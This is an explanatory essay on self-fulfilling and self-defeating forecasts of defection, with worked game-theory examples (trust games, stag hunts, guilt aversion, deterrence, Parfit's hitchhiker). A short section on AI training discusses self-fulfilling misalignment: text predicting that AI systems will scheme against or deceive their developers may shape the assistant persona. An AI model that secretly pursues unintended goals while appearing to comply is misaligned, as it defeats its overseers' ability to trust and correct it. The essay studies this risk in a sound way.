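# When predicting an agent's defection changes whether it defects

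## What it means for a forecast of defection to change behaviour

A forecast of defection is a prediction that someone will break a cooperative arrangement for their own gain. Managers make such forecasts about staff who may quit, banks about borrowers who may default, and developers about AI models that may deceive the people overseeing them. People usually act on these forecasts, and doing so can change whether the defection happens.

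Suppose a manager reads in a software report that an employee will probably leave within the year. The manager does not want an important project to depend on somebody who is about to leave, and gives the employee's place on it to a colleague. Four months later the employee resigns. Whether the report was right depends on what it predicted. The resignation fits a prediction that the employee would leave whatever the manager did. But if the prediction was that the employee would leave under the conditions at the time, including a place on the project, nobody can know whether it was right, because the manager changed those conditions. The employee may also have resigned because of losing the project, in which case the report helped cause the resignation that seems to confirm it.

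Companies buy software that predicts which employees will quit. Dave Zielinski, writing in 2020 for SHRM, a professional association for human-resources staff, described models that give each employee a "flight risk" score based on factors such as absenteeism, commuting time and the time since the last promotion. Ben Eubanks, an analyst Zielinski interviewed, warned that managers may withhold training from people with high scores, even though the chance to develop is a large part of why many employees stay loyal. The warning comes from a practitioner and includes no count of how often managers do this.

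The predictor is whoever makes the forecast and acts on it, and the agent is the person, firm or AI system the forecast is about. Defection need not be immoral. An employee who quits for better pay may wrong nobody, but does end an arrangement the manager relied on. A self-fulfilling forecast helps to cause the outcome it predicts, and a self-defeating forecast helps to prevent it. If the manager had responded with a pay rise and the employee had stayed because of it, the same report would have been self-defeating, and at the end of the year it would have looked like a false alarm.

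### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained it with an invented bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). One Wednesday in 1932, an unusual queue forms at the flourishing Last National Bank because of a rumour that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their savings, and the lengthening queue persuades others to do the same. Even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once, and by the end of Thursday this one has failed. In Merton's account, the bank was solvent when the rumour began and would have survived for many years without it.

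Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour, which makes the false idea come true. He called the result a "reign of error", since a person who spread a false rumour that a bank was failing can point to the ruined bank as proof.

One of Merton's real cases is a forecast of defection in the strict sense. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they would break strikes. Thousands of Black workers then took work from employers whose staff were on strike, because they were unemployed after the First World War and shut out of the unions and many other jobs. The unionists cited this as their reason for the exclusion, but Merton argued that the exclusion came first, because Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. The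 comparison is loose, since those industries may have differed in other ways, but it is the right kind because it shows what happened when the predictors acted differently.

Merton's condition that the belief must start out false is hard to apply, though. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. The crowd may have had no settled character beforehand, in which case the police were not wrong about it. Biggs therefore replaces Merton's condition with a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have been different if the police had believed something else and acted on that. The same difficulty arises with most forecasts of defection, because they are probabilities. If a forecast gives one employee a 60% chance of leaving, a later resignation cannot show that the forecast was false at the outset.

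*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* drops the condition, so it includes cases that Merton's definition excludes. Merton's bank would not have failed without the rumour, but a forecast can also cause an outcome that would have happened anyway for another reason. For example, an employee who is forecast to resign may lose a project as a result and resign over it in spring, when they would otherwise have resigned in autumn to move abroad. Both cases count as self-fulfilling under the broad definition used above. That definition seems right for someone asking who caused the resignation, but a manager deciding what to do needs to know whether keeping the employee on the project would have changed anything.

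Biggs keeps the condition, absent from the broad definition, that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened and think the belief merely reflected reality. Such misunderstanding is common but not essential. For example, doctors who withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a poor outcome know that their decision will lead to the death they forecast.

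### Three routes from a forecast to an outcome

A forecast can change an agent's behaviour when the agent learns of it. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) treats this mechanism as central, with people coming to believe a prediction and adjusting what they do to get what they want. Its opening example, taken from the philosopher Roger Buck, is an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, so the glut never arrives. In the workplace, a forecast can instead help bring about what it predicts. The consultancy Korn Ferry has warned that an indiscreet manager may signal to an employee with a high flight-risk score that it is time to start looking for another job.

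A forecast can also change an agent's behaviour without the agent hearing of it, because the predictor acts on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges higher interest to customers its model rates as likely to default. This makes repayment harder, and more of them default than the model predicted. In an example from *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a forecast of insolvency may decide whether a troubled firm gets the loan that would have kept it in business. Predictors can also act deliberately to prevent what they forecast. Some American school districts estimate each pupil's chance of graduating so that they can give extra help to those with a low chance. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) focuses on cases like this, in which a decision about an individual changes their outcome but not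 their background or past test scores. This work is part of performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies predictions which change the data they are judged on.

Older economic theory paid more attention to whether a forecast was published. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself, and in the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes the private ones as having no causal powers. This distinction doesn't work for forecasts of defection, because private forecasts can also change behaviour. A risk score that a bank never discloses can still push a borrower into default if somebody uses it to set the interest rate.

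The predictor's action may also raise the number of recorded defections without changing anyone's behaviour. When police send extra patrols to an area where software predicts crime, the officers make more arrests there, even if the residents behave as before. Similarly, a manager who goes through a suspected employee's expense claims line by line will find more irregularities than in those of an equally honest colleague whom nobody checks.

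The remaining route, training, applies to AI models. A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each word or fragment that could come next. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers to raise the probability of the word or fragment that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including a story about a treacherous computer. In post-training, developers adjust the numbers further, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own attempts, until the model reliably behaves as a helpful assistant.

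People's expectations of AI can affect a model in both pretraining and post-training. The pretraining text includes fiction, journalism and research in which AI systems turn on their makers, and in post-training the developers' suspicions influence which behaviour they reward or penalise. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a widely repeated forecast that AI models will scheme (secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend while appearing to comply) becomes part of the text that shapes the Assistant. The hypothesis that such text makes models less aligned is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Marks, Lindsey and Olah recommend adding favourable portrayals of AI to the training data.

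Anthropic, which published the persona account, is less sure whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond those of the character, and whether the account will still fit models that undergo much longer post-training. There is some reason for the second doubt, because improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment.

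Training also changes the question of what would have happened without the forecast. We can imagine the same employee in the same job with a manager who never saw the report, but removing the forecast from a model's training text would produce a different model.

### "Will it defect?" and "Will it defect if I do this?"

The manager needed to know the risk of departure under each decision, but the forecast gave an average over both. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that employees of this kind leave 30% of the time if they keep their project and 60% of the time if they lose it, and that managers have so far taken two in three of them off their projects. Then (1/3 × 30%) + (2/3 × 60%) = 50% of them left, and software fitted to the company's records will report a risk of 50%. That is accurate as an average, but this employee's risk is either 30% or 60%, depending on what the manager decides.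 The average also hides the one fact that bears on the decision, which is that losing the project doubles the risk. A manager who knew this might still reassign the work if a departure halfway through would be ruinous.

An employer choosing between actions needs to know how likely an employee is to leave under each one. A single forecast of whether the employee will leave can't guide that choice, because it either rests on an unstated assumption about which action the employer will take or averages over several.

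Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) make the point formally with a simplified epidemic in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half prevents the outbreak, while a forecast of one half or less lets it happen, so no single probability is accurate. The pair of forecasts "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do.

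Their result requires two conditions, and both can easily fail where people suspect each other. First, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action. An employee who keeps the project but hears that the manager expects a resignation may behave differently from one who keeps it and hears nothing, so the options have to include what the manager says as well as what the manager does. Second, no hidden factor can influence both the action and the outcome. If managers in the past mostly reassigned people who were already visibly restless, the 60% in the records overstates the harm of reassignment. In lending, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could deal with the effect of its interest rates by predicting default separately for each rate, but they consider it harder to correct for customers who change their finances to look safe to the model.

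A forecast can be correct and still mislead the person who uses it. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) invent a defendant called Terrell, who is eighteen and has no criminal record. A risk-assessment tool rates him as likely to reoffend, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. Terrell joins a gang there for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man on its behalf. The rating was correct about Terrell after prison, but that does not show how likely he was to reoffend on probation, which is what the judge needed to know.

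### The basic trust game

Economists study these situations using the trust game, a simplified model in which one player can hand over something of value and the other can repay the trust or keep the gain. Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007) give an example in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*. The truster knows of a profitable opportunity and can make 100 from it by acting alone. If the truster tells the trustee about it, the trustee can make 200, and then either returns 150 and keeps 50 or keeps everything.

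| | Trustee repays | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Truster shares the opportunity** | truster 150, trustee 50 | truster 0, trustee 200 |
| **Truster acts alone** | truster 100 | truster 100 |

(The example leaves open what the trustee receives when the truster acts alone.) Three features make this a matter of trust, which Bacharach and colleagues call exposure, improvement and temptation. The truster gets 0 instead of 100 if the trustee defects (exposure) and 150 if the trustee repays (improvement). The trustee gains 150 by defecting (temptation).

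Suppose the truster forecasts a probability *p* that the trustee will defect. Sharing the opportunity brings the truster 150 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 100 only if *p* is below one third. A truster who cares only about the average payoff will therefore act alone whenever *p* is above one third. The trustee then has no chance to repay or defect, so the forecast is never tested. Exclusion generally leaves forecasts untested in this way. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

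If the truster shares, a trustee who cares only about money keeps everything, whatever the truster expected. The forecast can change the trustee's choice only if the trustee cares about something else. Laboratory players often seem to, since many of them repay. Bacharach and colleagues examine one possible motive, trust responsiveness, which is the tendency to repay trust because one believes one is trusted. They distinguish the trustee's actual probability of repaying, the truster's confidence in being repaid, and the trustee's estimate of that confidence. Trust responsiveness means that the trustee's estimate affects the probability of repaying. A correlation between the two is not enough to establish this, because honest people may assume that others expect honesty of them, and the two would then rise together without either causing the other.

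So a doubt that the truster hides completely does no harm in this way, but a trustee who wrongly senses doubt may defect because of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trustee repays 80% of the time when the truster seems confident and 50% of the time when the truster seems doubtful. Sharing the opportunity is then worth 120 to the truster in the first case and 75 in the second, while acting alone is worth 100 in both. Letting the doubt show therefore makes sharing worse than acting alone.

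## Working out why an agent would react to being suspected

If a trustee is less likely to repay when the truster seems doubtful, the remedy depends on the reason. A trustee who fears that the truster is about to cheat may need reassurance, while one who thinks the relationship is nearly over may need a reason to expect it to last. Hiding the doubt would prevent some of these reactions but not others.

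Game theorists and philosophers have described at least six mechanisms that could make an agent react to being suspected. Pre-emption, guilt aversion, the information that control reveals, and having less to lose all tend to make a suspected agent defect more. Deterrence and the advantage of having a predictable character tend to make it defect less. Several mechanisms can operate at once, so the overall effect depends on which are strongest in a given case.

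### Pre-emption

Suppose two partners run a business and share its bank account. If the business continues, it is worth 4 to each of them. If one empties the account and the other doesn't, the first gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both try to empty it, each gets 1. Since 3 is less than 4, neither gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other will.

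Suppose one partner thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating brings 4*q* on average, and defecting brings 3*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Cooperating is at least as good only if *q* is 1/2 or more. A partner who puts *q* at 0.8 therefore cooperates, expecting 3.2 rather than 2.6. If this partner then learns that the other suspects them of planning to raid the account, *q* falls, say to 0.4, because the other now has a reason to get to the bank first. Cooperating is now worth 1.6 and defecting 1.8, so the partner takes the money despite never having wanted to.

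Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied it to states that would all prefer to disarm but dread disarming alone. Jervis pointed out that a hunter who voices suspicion of the others gives them reason to fear that this hunter will leave. They become more likely to leave, which gives the first hunter more reason to leave too.

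Small suspicions do not necessarily grow. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, tested whether they always do, using the example of a householder who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns, and both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling noted that partners who might each run off with the joint assets are in the same position.

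In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some probability of attacking for no good reason, for example by mistake, and both players know these probabilities. Attacking first is then the better choice only if the other player's probability of attacking is above 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both probabilities are 0.2, neither player attacks out of fear and the risk from each stays at 0.2. If one is 0.8 and the other 0.2, the player with the lower probability attacks in self-defence, and the other foresees this and attacks too. Fear therefore either leaves the risk unchanged or makes an attack certain, rather than raising the risk in a gradual spiral.

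Schelling did get a spiral by changing the assumptions. In one version, the players are nervous, and each becomes more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened. In another, they have imperfect warning systems. A player who thinks an attack has become more likely will set the alarm to go off on weaker evidence. This increases the chance of a false alarm, which gives the other player more to fear. The warning-system version seems closer to how organisations behave. For instance, a bank that expects more fraud may freeze accounts on weaker evidence, and honest customers who hear of it may move their money elsewhere.

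Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that players who calculate calmly can also spiral if they don't know each other's preferences. Two governments each decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows only its own cost *c* of building. A government loses *d* if only the other builds, and gains a small advantage *μ* if only it builds. If a government expects the other to build with probability *p*, it builds whenever *c* is at most (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

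Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* = 10, *μ* = 0.4 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.4 build regardless of what the other government does. A government that expects a 5% chance of facing one of these will build if its own cost is below 0.88, which brings the share that builds to 11%. At 11%, the cut-off rises to about 1.46 and the share to 18%. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, although every government, even the most aggressive, would have been better off if none had built.

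Baliga and Sjöström proved that this happens whenever *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less. So the spiral continues only if each step draws in enough governments to cause the next. If the other 95% all had costs above 4, none would join and the share would stay at 5%. The spiral also requires uncertainty on both sides. With the original numbers, if everyone knew that one government's cost was above 0.88, that government and almost any opponent could hold back.

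Talking can help even when nobody can enforce a promise. Baliga and Sjöström added a stage in which each government sends a hawkish or a dovish message, and found an outcome in which the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero, provided that governments determined to build are rare enough. Moderately aggressive governments have a reason to identify themselves because they care most about matching what the other side does, and sending a hawkish message lets them do that. If both governments send hawkish messages, both hold back, and if only one does, both build. Since the moderately aggressive governments have identified themselves, two governments that send dovish messages can reasonably trust each other. Talk would not solve Schelling's problem of faulty alarms, because the danger there comes from mistakes.

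Reducing the loss from being cheated can also stop the spiral. Jervis gives the example of a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, because each feared being among the last to leave, when property would sell for little. In the partnership, insurance that pays 0.5 to the partner left with an empty account lowers the confidence needed to cooperate from 1/2 to 1/3. The partner who had lost faith and put *q* at 0.4 would then cooperate.

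### Guilt aversion

Some agents dislike giving others less than they expected. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2006) models this by subtracting guilt from the agent's monetary payoff. Guilt is a weight *g* multiplied by the shortfall the agent causes, which is what the other person expected minus what they got. Payoffs in ordinary game theory depend only on what happens, so the paper uses psychological games, in which payoffs can also depend on what people believe. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989.

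In the basic trust game, a truster who shares the opportunity and is confident of repayment with probability *c* expects 150*c*. A trustee who keeps everything gets 200 instead of 50 but leaves the truster 150*c* short of that expectation, and the resulting guilt subtracts *g* × 150*c* from the trustee's payoff. Repaying is at least as good as keeping the money only if *g* × *c* is at least 1, so for a trustee with *g* = 1.25 the threshold is *c* = 0.8. If the truster's confidence is 0.9, keeping the money is worth 200 − 168.75 = 31.25, which is less than the 50 from repaying. At a confidence of 0.7 it is worth 68.75, so the trustee keeps it. A trustee with *g* below 1 never repays, however much the truster expects.

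Low expectations therefore weaken the trustee's reason not to betray. As with trust responsiveness, the effect depends on the trustee's estimate of *c*, so an employer who jokes about counting the cash may weaken that reason even if the joke was innocent.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also considered people who mind being blamed rather than causing a loss. In their example, Cleo has $2, which Ann and Bob can each try to steal. A lone thief gets all of it, and two thieves get $1 each. With a guilt weight of 1.5, if Ann cares about Cleo's loss, her guilt from stealing alone is equivalent to losing $3. This exceeds the $2 she would gain, so she abstains. If she cares only about blame, and Cleo would think Ann and Bob equally likely to be the thief, her guilt is equivalent to losing only $1.50, so she steals. For people who mind blame, a system that identifies the culprit strengthens guilt even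 if no one is punished.

Theories of kindness can predict the reverse. If a truster shares the opportunity despite expecting to lose by it, the trustee may see this as generous and want to return the favour. Bacharach and colleagues examined a theory by Falk and Fischbacher, which measures the kindness of an act by how much the truster expects the trustee to get, minus what the truster expects to get. In the basic trust game this is 200 − 300*c*, where *c* is the truster's confidence. Sharing scores 50 at a confidence of 0.5 and −70 at 0.9, so more confidence makes it less kind. By this measure, kindness can't explain why a trustee would repay a truster who shares only when it pays on average, because that truster's confidence must be above two thirds, where the score is negative.

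### What control reveals about other people

Employees may learn about their colleagues from how their employer treats them. A new recruit who finds that the firm checks every receipt may conclude that people there often cheat on expenses. This could matter to someone who is willing to be honest but doesn't want to be the only one.

Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm*, models a workforce with three types of employee. Some are always selfish and some are always fair. The rest are conformists, who behave fairly if they think the always-fair employees outnumber the always-selfish ones, and selfishly otherwise. The employer knows from experience how common fair employees are, and chooses between trusting and controlling the staff. Conformists don't know how common they are, so they infer it from the employer's choice.

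Suppose a fair employee produces 10 whether trusted or controlled, while a selfish one produces 4 under control and nothing under trust. In one firm, 60% of the staff are fair, 20% are selfish and 20% are conformists. In another, 20% are fair, 60% are selfish and 20% are conformists. If conformists take trust as a sign that most people are fair and control as a sign that they are not, average output is as follows.

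| | Employer trusts | Employer controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Most employees with fixed characters are fair** | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| **Most are selfish** | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The employer with mostly fair staff does better by trusting and the other employer does better by controlling, so the conformists' interpretation is correct. If the employer with mostly fair staff introduced controls, the share of employees who behave selfishly would rise from 20% to 40%. Control would get some work out of the selfish employees, but not enough to make up for the work lost from the conformists it discouraged.

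This example also shows why comparisons between real firms can mislead. The trusting firm produces 8.0 and the controlling firm 5.2, but if the controlling firm copied the trusting one, its output would fall to 4.0. Much of the difference comes from the staff each firm already had.

Trust conveys information only if a pessimistic employer would lose too much by faking it. With these payoffs, conformists must make up between one seventh and one third of the staff for that to hold. Below one seventh, there are too few conformists to influence, so even the optimistic employer controls. Above one third, the pessimistic employer would also pretend to trust, and trust would no longer show which type the employer is. Sliwka showed that raising fixed pay can restore the signal in that case by making the pretence more costly.

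Control can improve behaviour if it changes who works for the firm. Sliwka considered conformists who copy only their immediate colleagues. If control drives out enough selfish employees while the fair ones stay, the conformists end up with fair colleagues and behave fairly too.

In Sliwka's model, control discourages an employee by showing what the employer thinks of people in general. It can therefore discourage someone who doesn't feel personally accused, or whom the employer has never met. A check that the law requires of every employer should do much less harm, because the employee learns nothing from it about what this employer has seen. The model leaves out employees who resent any check, whatever the reason for it, and they would still react to a legally required one.

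### Less to lose

People often keep their word because they want the relationship to continue. A forecast that they will defect can weaken this motive, for example if it leads the other side to plan for the end of the relationship.

The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is always better in a single round. But suppose the players meet repeatedly, and each responds to a defection by defecting forever. Let *δ* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while defecting now is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cooperating is at least as good if *δ* is 1/2 or more.

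An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 therefore cooperates, which is worth 7.5 compared with 6.5 for defecting. Now suppose the other player becomes suspicious, which gives the relationship a 20% chance of ending after each round, whatever the agent does. The next round is then worth only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of this one. Cooperating is worth about 5.77 and defecting about 5.92, so the agent defects. An employee who expects to lose their job however well they behave is in the same position.

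Worse terms can have the same effect. If suspicion reduces what the agent gets from cooperating from 3 to 2.5, the required discount factor rises to (5 − 2.5)/(5 − 1) = 0.625, so the agent, whose discount factor is 0.6, defects. The agent is like a borrower who can afford to repay a loan but no longer finds the relationship with the bank worth the money, rather than one who struggles to repay because the interest has risen.

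In both versions the agent has to notice the change, because a secret plan to end the relationship can't affect what the agent expects. But the agent doesn't have to know the reason for the change. A supplier that sees its orders shrinking may start cutting corners without suspecting that the customer doubted its honesty.

### Deterrence

Suspicion may also reduce defection by making it riskier or less profitable. Suppose the trustee in the basic trust game cares only about money and must pay a fine of 300 if an inspector catches them keeping everything. Keeping everything brings an extra 150, so it pays only if the chance of getting caught is below one half. If the chance is 30%, the trustee gains 60 on average by defecting. If a forecast of defection leads to more inspections and the chance rises to 60%, the trustee would lose 30 on average by defecting, so they repay instead, which makes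 the forecast self-defeating.

A threat to end the relationship if the agent cheats gives it a reason to be honest, but an agent that expects the relationship to end anyway has less to lose by cheating. Managers can easily undermine their own threat, for example by telling an employee that one more mistake will mean dismissal and then advertising the employee's job.

Deterrence can also weaken guilt. The trustee with a guilt weight of 1.25 repays without any inspection when the truster's confidence seems to be 0.9. Suppose the truster announces a 5% chance of inspection and the trustee infers that the truster's confidence is only 0.7. The expected fine is 15, so keeping everything is worth 200 − 131.25 − 15 = 53.75, slightly more than the 50 from repaying. The trustee now defects, which it would not have done without the announcement. A 10% chance of inspection would have been enough to prevent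 this.

When both sides fear each other, much depends on what a precaution does to the person who cooperates. Schelling described two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the vault, so that neither can open it alone. If one can't afford a padlock, the other benefits from buying them one. In the partnership with the shared account, a measure that reduces what a lone defector can take from 3 to 1 lowers the confidence each partner needs from 1/2 to 1/4. But if one partner takes precautions that would let them ruin the other, so that the other would get −3 instead of 0 by cooperating with a defector, the other needs a confidence of 4/5 to cooperate and may empty the account over a modest doubt.

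During the Cold War, people who thought mutual distrust caused wars wanted the United States to be friendly towards the Soviet Union, while those who blamed undeterred aggressors wanted it to be tough. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their model can't settle which group was right, because it assumes that distrust is the likely cause. Someone who forecasts defection faces the same choice between being friendly and being tough, and needs to know whether the agent would defect even if it were sure of the other side's good faith.

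### Predictable dispositions and Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent who knows that others will try to predict their conduct has a reason to become someone whose good conduct is easy to predict. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other person nearby is a stranger with a car, and the driver promises them a large reward on arrival for a ride home. But the driver can't lie convincingly, and knows that they never do anything they believe to be worse for themselves. Once home, the driver would have nothing to gain by paying. The stranger can tell this and leaves the driver in the desert.

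Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the stranded driver, the reward is $1,000, and the stranger predicts correctly 99% of the time. Someone who will pay gets 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average. Someone who won't pay gets a lift only when the stranger makes a mistake, so they get 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. Because the rescue is worth so much more than the reward, an accuracy slightly above 50% is enough to make it better to be the kind of person who pays.

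Prediction reduces defection here before anyone suspects the agent, but only if the forecast depends on what the agent is really like. An employee whose flight-risk score is based on the length of their commute can't improve it by becoming more loyal, so the mechanism gives them no reason to try.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to pay once safely home. In causal decision theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the best effects. By then, the only effect of paying that matters is losing $1,000, so the agent should not pay. On Parfit's account of self-interest, paying is still irrational, but it can be rational to acquire a disposition to pay. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that no threat can influence him. Taking the drug is rational, although what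 he does under its influence is not. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

Supporters of functional decision theory think that the payment itself is rational. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe an agent who asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, rather than which physical act would. The stranger's prediction depends on that procedure, so the driver gets out of the desert only if the procedure leads to payment. Both sides can agree that it is better to be a person who pays, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to hand over the money once the lift is over.

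In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that whether people who pay do better depends on who is counted. Among people who have already reached home, those who keep the $1,000 are richer. People who pay do better only if the comparison includes those left in the desert. Schwarz accepts that this wider comparison makes sense when designing an agent, but denies that it shows what an agent should do in a particular situation. For example, someone who will be ruined unless they pay a blackmailer $1 should pay, even if blackmailers are less likely to target people who never pay.

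MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a harsher case, in which an agent must take one of two boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb, and the right one costs $100. An extremely reliable predictor put the bomb in the left box after predicting that the agent would take the right one. Functional decision theory implies that the agent should take the left box and burn to death, because someone who would do that would almost certainly have found no bomb there. Defenders reply that such an agent would almost never face the bomb. MacAskill objects that an agent who is certain what each choice will bring should choose the better outcome. By the same principle, the driver who has reached home should keep the money, so anyone who finds it obvious that the driver should pay has to reject the principle or explain why it doesn't apply.

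The dispute matters less for most forecasts of defection than it seems to. Schwarz points out that agents who follow causal decision theory can get the same advantage if they care about things that give them a reason to pay. A driver who would find the guilt of cheating a rescuer worse than losing $1,000 will pay, and the stranger can predict that. Reputation and enforceable contracts can have the same effect. The theories differ in what they recommend only for an agent who has no such motive when it is time to pay, and even then the predictor needs to know what the agent will do rather than what would be rational.

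### What the agent has to know

A customer who never hears of a risk score still has less to lose by defecting if the bank shortens the loan, and may be deterred from fraud if the bank asks to see accounts more often. Pre-emption, guilt and conformity, however, depend on what the agent thinks the predictor believes. They disappear if the agent attributes the new treatment to something else, such as a change in the law, but keeping the prediction secret doesn't prevent them if the agent guesses the reason.

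| Mechanism | Usual effect on defection | What the agent must know or believe | Does it work if the agent notices the treatment but not the suspicion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | More | The predictor may defect first | No, unless the treatment itself looks like preparation to defect |
| Guilt aversion | More | The predictor expects little | No |
| Information from control | More among conformists | The predictor chose control because cheating is common | No |
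| Less to lose | More | The relationship may end soon or has become less valuable | Yes |
| Deterrence | Less | Defecting has become riskier or less profitable | Yes |
| Predictable dispositions | Less | Others predict the agent's conduct and act on the prediction | Yes, if the agent knows that such predictions are common |

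## Calculating which forecasts hold once they are acted on

Several of these mechanisms can affect the same agent at once, and a predictor needs to know their combined effect. The response function *r*(*p*) gives the probability of defection that results when the predictor forecasts probability *p* and acts on it. Suppose a bank's model gives a group of borrowers a 20% chance of default, the bank raises their interest rates, and 35% of them default. Then *r*(0.2) = 0.35. The forecast was too low, although it might have been right if the bank had ignored it.

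Raising the forecast to 35% might not correct the error, because the bank might respond by raising rates further and cause more defaults. The bank needs a self-consistent forecast, a forecast *p* that equals *r*(*p*), the defection rate it produces. On a graph of *r*(*p*) against *p*, self-consistent forecasts lie where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve slopes up if suspicion provokes defection and down if suspicion deters it. Its shape depends on the predictor's policy as well as on the agents, so the same borrowers can have different response functions at different banks.

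### Can a forecast allow for its own effect?

Morgenstern argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts invalidate themselves, which implies that no such forecast can hold once people act on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Morgenstern saw this as a basic difference between predicting nature and predicting society, and thought economic theory and statistics alone could not overcome it.

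A forecaster can account for the reaction when calculating the forecast. Suppose a company audits its contractors more often when it expects more of them to overcharge, and that after a forecast of *p*, the share who overcharge is *r*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. Without audits, 60% would overcharge. A forecast of 60% leads to so many audits that only 30% do. If the forecaster then switches to 30%, the company audits less and 45% overcharge. But a forecast of 40% is correct, because it leads to just enough audits for 40% to overcharge.

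Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that, under broad conditions, there is a price forecast that stays correct once people act on it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading or the trailing candidate.

For a single probability, a self-consistent forecast must exist if *r* is continuous, which means that it has no sudden jumps. Let *d*(*p*) = *r*(*p*) − *p*, the amount by which actual defection exceeds the forecast. At *p* = 0, *d* is *r*(0), which can't be negative. At *p* = 1, it is *r*(1) − 1, which can't be positive. Because *d* is also continuous, it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and that *p* is a self-consistent forecast. On a graph, this is where *r* meets the diagonal.

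The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but finding it is harder. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know *r*, including how much people will believe the forecast. If the company only half trusts the forecaster and audits less than expected, 40% is no longer correct.

Palacio-Vera also modelled groups whose members choose whether to cooperate or defect and revise their expectations after each mistake. Members can be "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, or "trackers", who copy what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If enough members are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If nearly all are trackers, a forecast can come true because everyone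 believes it, and the forecaster's main problem is being believed.

Economists have disagreed about how far the 1954 result extends. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where a public forecast defeats itself. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. The short proof still holds for a single probability of defection if *r* is continuous.

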